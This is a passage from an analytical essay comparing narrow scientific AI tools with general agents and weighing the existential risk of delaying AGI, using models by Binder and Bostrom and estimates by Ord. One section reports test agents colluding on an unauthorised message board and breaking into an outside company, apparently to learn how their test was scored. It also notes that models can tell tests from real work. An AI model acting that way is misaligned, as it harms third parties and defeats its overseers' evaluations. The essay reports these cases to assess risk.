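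Vaccine research has checks too, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. If 1 candidate in 1,000 would protect people, and a laboratory test passes every good candidate but also 2 per cent of the useless ones, only about 1 in 21 of the candidates that pass will work. Testing all 21 in trials with 30,000 volunteers each is not feasible. More intelligence would help by proposing better candidates, and so would a more accurate laboratory test, but an AI that only proposed more candidates would help much less.

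Engineers can quickly check a power grid plan in simulation, so software can search through many plans. But the simulation includes only the failures its designers thought of. In April 2025, a chain of voltage surges blacked out almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, a type of collapse that Europe's grid operators had not seen before. An agent could learn from such an event afterwards, but grid operators would not let it cause thousands of real blackouts to learn from. Treaties offer little to simulate. Each one happens once, its success may take decades to judge, and the parties disagree about what success means.

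The time an agent saves also depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and an agent gets it right 46 per cent of the time. If the researcher can check the result in 20 minutes, and redoes the task when the result is wrong, the average time falls to just under two hours. If checking takes 90 minutes, the average rises to slightly more than three hours.

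Developers of narrow tools and developers of general agents both need tasks whose answers can be checked, as they can in weather forecasting. General agents therefore have their clearest advantage on tasks where somebody can check the answer but nobody has built a special tool, such as writing an unusual piece of analysis software. Science has a great many such tasks. Neither kind of AI can readily learn which compromise two rival governments would keep.

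### General and specialised models on the same task

Fair comparisons between narrow and general AI are rare, because the leading general models do not try to do what AlphaFold does. One of the best comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, but people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, an advanced version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 working from the ordinary text, within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. This was not a controlled comparison, since the problems were different and the field had a year to improve. Still, the general system outscored the specialised ones on a well-defined task with clear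 scoring, the kind that should suit narrow tools best.

Drug research gives a more mixed result. In 2025 Google researchers made TxGemma by training a general language model further on data about molecules, proteins and diseases. They compared it with the best specialised models on 66 tasks, such as predicting whether a compound is toxic. TxGemma was better on 26, about as good on 24, and worse on 16. Its developers made this comparison themselves, taking the specialised models' results from earlier papers. TxGemma also follows the mixture Aguirre recommends, general training and then concentrated training in one field, so its success fits his looser version of the narrow-tools position better than the strict one.

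In other areas, specialised programs remain essential. The Virtual Lab's agents needed them, and weather forecasters still do. The evidence from both sides fits a division of labour in which general models read, write code and plan, while specialised programs model protein shapes and the atmosphere.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Comparisons of speed and accuracy leave out the risks of autonomy. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, an outside company whose platform researchers use to share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

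OpenAI had given these agents hacking tasks, so the break-in is weak evidence of how often an agent that analyses battery data would do the same. But developers train most agents to score well, so an agent running drug experiments might also find it easier to influence the measurement than to improve the drug. Drexler's worry about combined services also looks more serious now, since several hundred agents acted together in a way that OpenAI had not planned.

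Testing agents beforehand gives only partial protection. METR reports that recent models are getting better at telling tests of their behaviour from ordinary tasks, often because something about the setting looks fake, so an agent that behaves well in a test may behave differently at work. A program that predicts the path of a hurricane can be wrong, and people may die as a result, but it will not try to break into its evaluator's computers. Some tasks may be worth the extra danger of an autonomous agent. That danger is harder to justify where a person could approve each important step with a delay of a few hours, as in most research on steel, crops or vaccines.

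### Who would pay for narrow tools

If governments restricted general models, somebody would still have to pay for the specialised ones. Aguirre expects companies to redirect their money towards smaller, more varied and more specialised systems. That would probably happen in profitable fields such as drug discovery. But investors spend so much on general AI because they hope to sell it to every industry. The largest American technology companies planned more than $300 billion of capital spending for 2025, mostly on data centres, and much of that money would go elsewhere if the only expected return were from something like a better tool for mapping fisheries.

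Narrow tools need much less money than general agents. Their main expense is often data, which governments have sometimes already bought. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined and shared over five decades, and the archive would cost an estimated $20 billion to replace. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, funded by 23 countries, began running its own AI forecasting model in February 2025. Public money could support similar tools for plant breeding, virus surveillance or power grids. Aguirre proposes a national programme in the United States for AI in science, run by the government's energy, science and health research agencies.

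The American government started a public programme for scientific AI, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025. A month later the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so even this public programme relies partly on the companies that build general models.

General agents are also expensive for scientists. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000. A typical grant from the US National Institutes of Health, roughly $600,000 a year, would cover the median researcher's use for about one working year and leave nothing for staff or equipment. Prices will fall, but for now a small antiviral laboratory may be better off with one good specialised program and a few hours of an agent's time.

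Narrow scientific work already depends on general models for much of its everyday work. Daniotti and colleagues estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) that AI wrote about three in ten of the Python functions that American programmers published at the end of 2024, and the share has surely grown. The estimate covers all kinds of software, but Python is the most common language for scientific analysis. Developers also make small specialised models by "distilling" large general ones, that is, by training the small model to imitate the large one's answers.

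Narrow tools have only recently come to depend on general models. DeepMind released AlphaFold's code in 2021, before any chatbot could have helped much with it. A ban on existing general models would slow the development of narrow tools considerably, because developers would lose their coding assistants and the models they distil. A cap that left the models of late 2026 in use would do much less harm at first. Scientists would keep the help they have now but lose later improvements. That loss would grow each year, since stronger models might have written better software or suggested experiments that nobody had thought of.

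## Weighing the risk of waiting against the risk of AGI

Comparing the risk of waiting with the risk of AGI requires estimating how much risk each year of waiting adds, how much of that risk AGI would remove, and how quickly researchers could make AGI safer in the meantime.

The benefit of AGI is only the reduction in risk beyond what narrow tools would achieve. Suppose a danger has a 4 per cent chance of destroying civilisation this century. If narrow tools would cut that to 2 per cent and AGI would cut it to 1 per cent, the benefit of AGI is 1 percentage point, not the full 3.

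### A rule for when to stop waiting

In a note to his 2026 paper, Bostrom summarises a simple model of this choice that Binder published in 2021. In the model, some catastrophe ends humanity each year with probability λ, the background hazard. People can deploy a superintelligence at any time *t*, and it is safe with probability *p*(*t*), which rises as safety research advances. A safe superintelligence ends all other danger, and an unsafe one kills everyone. The chance of a good outcome is therefore the chance of surviving until *t* multiplied by *p*(*t*).

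Each extra year of waiting lowers the chance of survival by the proportion λ and raises *p* by some proportion of its own. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the loss, so the best time to deploy comes when

*p*′(*t*) / *p*(*t*) = λ

where *p*′ is the rate at which *p* is rising. For example, if another year of research would raise the chance of safety from 90 to 91 per cent, *p* would grow by about 1.1 per cent. People should then wait unless the background hazard is above 1.1 per cent a year.

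If waiting carries a hazard of λ a year and the risk from the superintelligence shrinks by a constant fraction *k* each year, people should deploy once that risk has fallen to λ/(λ + *k*). With λ at 0.1 per cent and *k* at 10 per cent, that threshold is about 1 per cent.

The assumption that a safe superintelligence would remove every other danger is very generous. If a hazard λ₁ would remain afterwards, the condition becomes *p*′/*p* = λ − λ₁, so only the hazard that the superintelligence removes matters. Narrow tools reduce λ beforehand. If they cut it from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent a year, and a superintelligence would then cut it only to 0.025 per cent, the risk threshold falls from about 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent. People should then wait for a much safer system.

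In the original model, people should always deploy superintelligence eventually, however dangerous it is, because any constant hazard destroys humanity in the end. That conclusion holds only if the hazard would never fall below some fixed level without superintelligence and superintelligence could bring it close to zero.

Governments could also apply the rule selfishly. A government that feared a nuclear attack might put its own chance of destruction at 1 per cent a year, and would then accept a risk of about 9 per cent from superintelligence. A published safety technique that cut the risk from 15 to 5 per cent would then make the world less safe, because that government would deploy superintelligence when humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk reached 1 per cent.

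### A worked example

The best-known estimates of these hazards come from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which gives the chance that each causes an existential catastrophe over about a century. Ord repeated the main estimates in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024). The table converts each one into the cumulative risk over ten years, assuming the risk is the same every year.

| Danger | Chance over a century | Risk in ten years (percentage points) |
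|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.33 |
| **The four risks together** | **about 3.6%** | **0.36** |
| Unforeseen man-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 0.33 |
| Other man-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 0.20 |
| **Everything except AI** | **about 9%** | **0.90** |
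| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | |

On these figures, delaying AGI by ten years would add at most about 0.4 percentage points of risk from the four threats, even if AGI would have removed all of them immediately. Engineered pandemics account for nine-tenths of that. Nuclear war, climate change, ecological collapse and natural pandemics together add about 0.03 points, or 1 in 3,200.

A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if safety research during that time cut the risk from AI from 10 per cent to about 9.7 per cent. If unforeseen dangers and other man-made dangers are included, the delay adds about 0.9 percentage points of risk, and the risk from AI would have to fall to about 9.2 per cent. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a 2020 review, lists nanotechnology, lasting dictatorship and extreme scientific experiments among the "other" dangers.

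If all of the century's risk from the four dangers fell in the next 30 years, a ten-year delay would add about 1.2 percentage points of risk instead of 0.4. Ord's estimates also cover a century in which AGI may well arrive and reduce some of these dangers, so the risk without it could be somewhat greater.

Waiting would be less risky if narrow tools were already removing some of the danger. The next table assumes that the tools work from the start of the delay and do nothing about unforeseen or other man-made dangers.

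| Share of the four risks that narrow tools remove | Cost of a ten-year delay if AGI removes all the rest | Cost if AGI removes half the rest | Cost if AGI removes all the rest, plus all unforeseen and other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 points | 0.18 points | 0.90 points |
| A quarter | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Half | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Three-quarters | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Nine-tenths | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

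Because engineered pandemics account for most of the total, the right row depends mostly on how well DNA screening, early detection, clean air and controls on AI models would work. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risk thought that fairly ordinary safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. That figure is a guess and doesn't cover the risk that exists without AI, but it makes the lower rows believable. AI has probably also raised the risk of an engineered pandemic, so delaying stronger models might reduce part of the risk that this example treats as fixed.

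Most of the remaining case for AGI comes from the last column, unforeseen dangers, because narrow tools are weakest against them. But any number for them is a guess, and AGI would speed up the development of new technologies, some of which would be dangers of this kind.

### What a year of delay buys

Weighing the harms of delay described above against the risk of AGI requires an estimate of how much safer AGI would become during the delay. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built that year would have had about a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years to solve the problem. On these guesses, each year of research would cut the risk by about 1 percentage point.

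McAleese compares the gain from a year of safety research with risks that accumulate over time, such as nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters. Using Ord's figures, he puts the total of these risks at 0.003 per cent a year, roughly 300 times smaller than the gain. If these were the only other dangers, people could wait centuries before building AGI.

He then adds the dangers of particular new technologies, including engineered pandemics, and puts their combined risk at about 8 per cent over the century, close to Ord's figure for AI. This changes his conclusion, because a superintelligence that arrived first might help people through those dangers. He still thinks a delay would probably reduce total risk at first, since 8 per cent over a century is about 0.08 percentage points a year, a twelfth of the gain he estimates from a year's delay. He expects that gain to shrink as researchers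 solve the easier problems, until another year of delay would add more risk than it removes.

The 1-point gain is his own guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Binder's rule with Ord's numbers gives an idea of how heavily. Suppose people could deploy a superintelligence today with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe:

- If safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, and superintelligence would remove only the four risks, people should wait about 32 years, until the risk is about 0.3 per cent.
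- If superintelligence would also remove the unforeseen and other man-made dangers, they should wait about 23 years.
- If safety research cuts the risk by only a thousandth each year, they should deploy immediately in both cases, because waiting would achieve almost nothing.

Anyone who wants a long delay therefore has to explain why researchers would use the time well. Bostrom expects them to make the most progress just after AGI becomes possible, when they can study the actual system and use it in their work. He recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he also notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its competitors. A company that raced to build AGI might therefore be unable to pause for long without losing its lead.

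Delay can also backfire. If chips keep getting cheaper during a pause, more groups will be able to afford to build a superintelligence when it ends, including some with no safety staff. Bostrom adds that a pause could push the work into secret military programmes, lead governments to enforce it oppressively, or become a permanent ban. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully. They also make the simple models less reliable, because those models assume people can freely choose the deployment date.

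Under McAleese's preferred policy, governments would slow all the most dangerous technologies, not only AI, while funding protective ones. This would avoid part of the risk of waiting, because people could spend longer on AI safety without facing engineered viruses or nanotechnology in the meantime. It would need even more cooperation than slowing AI alone.

### Other estimates of the same risks

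Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is far higher than some others. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters spent months predicting disasters and trying to persuade each other. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The table compares the superforecasters' median answers, as Hadshar reports them, with Ord's estimates.

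| Cause | Existential catastrophe in about a century (Ord) | Extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | Catastrophe by 2100 (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| All causes | about 17% | 1% | 9.05% |

Ord's figure for engineered pathogens is about 330 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction. His covers existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors, but that difference can hardly explain so large a gap. With the superforecasters' numbers, a ten-year delay to AGI would add only about 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk from nuclear war and pandemics.

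Counting catastrophes that humanity would survive changes the comparison. The superforecasters thought AI about four times as likely to cause extinction as nuclear war and pandemics together, but they thought nuclear war and pandemics nearly three times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. A ten-year delay would then add up to 0.7 percentage points of risk. The four risks are therefore a better reason to build AGI for someone who wants to prevent hundreds of millions of deaths than for someone mainly worried about extinction. But nuclear war accounts for more than two-thirds of that added risk, and it is especially doubtful that AGI could prevent it. If AGI did nothing about nuclear war, the added risk would fall to about 0.2 points.

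The tournament's main AI forecasts also understate the danger of choosing to build AGI, because they include futures in which nobody builds it. Hadshar reports that in a follow-up survey, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent when told to assume AGI by 2070. AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent.

Ord reviewed his estimates in 2024 without publishing new numbers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because emissions were well below the worst scenarios and partly because scientists had narrowed the range of warming expected from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine and nuclear arms-control work lost a foundation that had supplied about 45 per cent of its funding. He saw changes in both directions for pandemics and AI. Even if the risk from nuclear war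 has tripled since 2020, that would add only about 0.02 percentage points to the risk from a ten-year delay.

A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), bears on whether AGI would reduce other dangers. Experts considered a slow future, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a fast one, in which by 2030 it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent in the slow future and 10 per cent in the fast one. In the fast future, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15 per cent.

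Experts attributed about 30 per cent of the total risk to AI in the slow future and 67 per cent in the fast one. A calculation from these medians suggests that other causes contribute about 5 percentage points in both futures. It is crude because medians cannot be combined exactly and some experts thought AI would play a part in nearly every catastrophe. Still, if experts had expected very capable AI to prevent most wars and pandemics, the risk from other causes should have been clearly lower in the fast future.

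People who work on AI risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. They were attending a meeting on existential security, and a reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who dismiss the danger seldom go to such meetings. Another reader noted that the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th.

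### How much the numbers are worth

Ord warned that his estimates show only the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low. A ten-year delay could therefore add about 0.1 to 1 percentage point of existential risk from engineered pandemics alone. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* considers even this range too narrow. It also doubts that environmental damage other than climate change is as dangerous as nuclear war, and finds it unclear whether Ord's AI estimate includes the risk of people misusing AI.

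Discussion has not settled the disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants in the tournament changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. The median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The format of the question also affects the estimates. Members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. The format probably affects experts less, but nobody knows how much less.

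The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 predictions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. It found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so their short-term records don't show which group is better at long-term forecasting.

Past data offer little help in estimating the risk of extinction from AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains that the few deaths AI has caused so far would suggest a tiny risk, but they come from current systems, not the future ones that people fear.

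Ranking dangers by estimated risk adds its own bias, because the top-ranked danger is often the one whose risk was most overestimated. Suppose ten dangers each have a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The highest estimate will usually be about 30 times too high, at around 3 per cent. The highest figures in Ord's list, for AI and engineered pandemics, are the most likely to be inflated in this way.

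Narayanan and Kapoor conclude, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not rely on forecasts of extinction from AI. Their objection applies equally to forecasts for engineered pandemics, and without those forecasts the four risks give hardly any existential reason to hurry to build AGI. Estimates of the ratios between risks may be more reliable than estimates of their size, because the tournament's organisers found that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. Ord and the superforecasters disagree enormously about the size of each risk, but both put AI at roughly three to four times the total for the other risks considered here. Neither estimated how much a delay would reduce the risk from AI, which matters more than any of these figures.

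### Where Bostrom's 97 per cent comes from

Bostrom's own model points to much greater haste because he takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts the future generations who would never live if humanity died out.

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch of superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it increases life expectancy whenever

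(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

In this model, the highest risk worth taking equals the proportion by which superintelligence would cut people's yearly chance of dying. In the paper's main case, that is 97 per cent. Bostrom calculates that it would be 33 per cent if superintelligence did not affect ageing and raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60.

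The same formula can be applied to the four risks alone. A life expectancy of 40 years means a yearly chance of dying of about 2.5 per cent. On Ord's estimates, the four risks account for about 0.036 percentage points of that. A superintelligence that eliminated them and did nothing else would add about seven months to the average life, and the highest risk worth taking would be about 1.5 per cent. Including unforeseen and other man-made dangers would raise that limit to 3.6 per cent. Nearly all of the 97 per cent therefore comes from curing ageing and ordinary disease.

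This also explains why Bostrom's advice on timing is so different from Binder's. Bostrom's model has the same structure, with a background hazard and an AI risk that falls over time. If the initial risk is *p*₀, safety improves at rate *r*, and the yearly chance of dying falls from *m*₀ to *m*₁ after a successful launch, the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if that is negative. With a 10 per cent initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives an immediate launch. Binder's rule gave a wait of about 32 years when superintelligence removed only the four risks. The hazard in Bostrom's model is about 70 times larger because it includes everybody who will die of old age.

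The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. With a 50 per cent initial risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice in the paper's basic model is to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best delay becomes about 29 years.

Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also warned in the online version that the existential-risk analysis he had set aside "might never get done". That analysis might find, as he argued in 2003, that even very long delays to technology could be best from an impersonal perspective if they lowered existential risk.

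### Objections to Bostrom's model

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's model counts only people alive today, although Bostrom made his name partly by arguing for the importance of future generations. In Häggström's view, Bostrom's remark that he is merely exploring one perspective lets him deny responsibility for a conclusion that AI companies in a hurry will be glad to quote. Häggström fears that policymakers will take the paper literally, and says that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first.

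Bostrom has answered similar complaints by pointing out that his earlier papers mostly took the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments make decisions. Philosophers often explore one moral view at a time, which is a fair defence of the paper, but it does not address the worry about how people will use a paper that covers only one side of the question.

Häggström also argues that the model replaces people's real preferences with an assumption about what is good for them. He thinks most people would refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with a substantial chance of everyone dying in 2030, and that they would refuse even at a risk of 1 per cent. One version of Bostrom's model allows for caution by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before, but moderate caution lengthens the best delays only somewhat. This version still leaves out people's wish for humanity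 to continue after their own death, a point that a reader of Bostrom's post also raised.

Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's people should consent before anyone builds a superintelligence. He does not demand that everyone agree, since that would amount to a ban. Someone who favors building it soon could reply that a majority vote to wait would condemn some old or ill people who might gladly take the risk. Bostrom makes the related point that the best date is earlier for them than for the young and healthy. But the comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a patient who chooses an operation risks only their own life, while these people would be risking everybody else's as well.

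Another objection concerns footnote 21 of the paper, where Bostrom writes that the risk of doom can also mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Under that reading, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it, because the survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas the first would probably leave nobody.

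Bostrom replied that 97 per cent is the level of risk at which life expectancy stops rising, and that he never called such a risk acceptable. He added that killing a random part of humanity may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Some people also care about inequality, and a lottery that left a few survivors with enormously long lives would be extremely unequal.

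These are good reasons not to treat the two bargains as morally identical. They are a weaker defence of the more elaborate models, which can also favour launching at high risk. With an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by 5 per cent a year, the timing formula gives a launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 per cent. Expected remaining life would then be about 774 years for people now alive, but there would be almost a one in three chance that nobody came after them.
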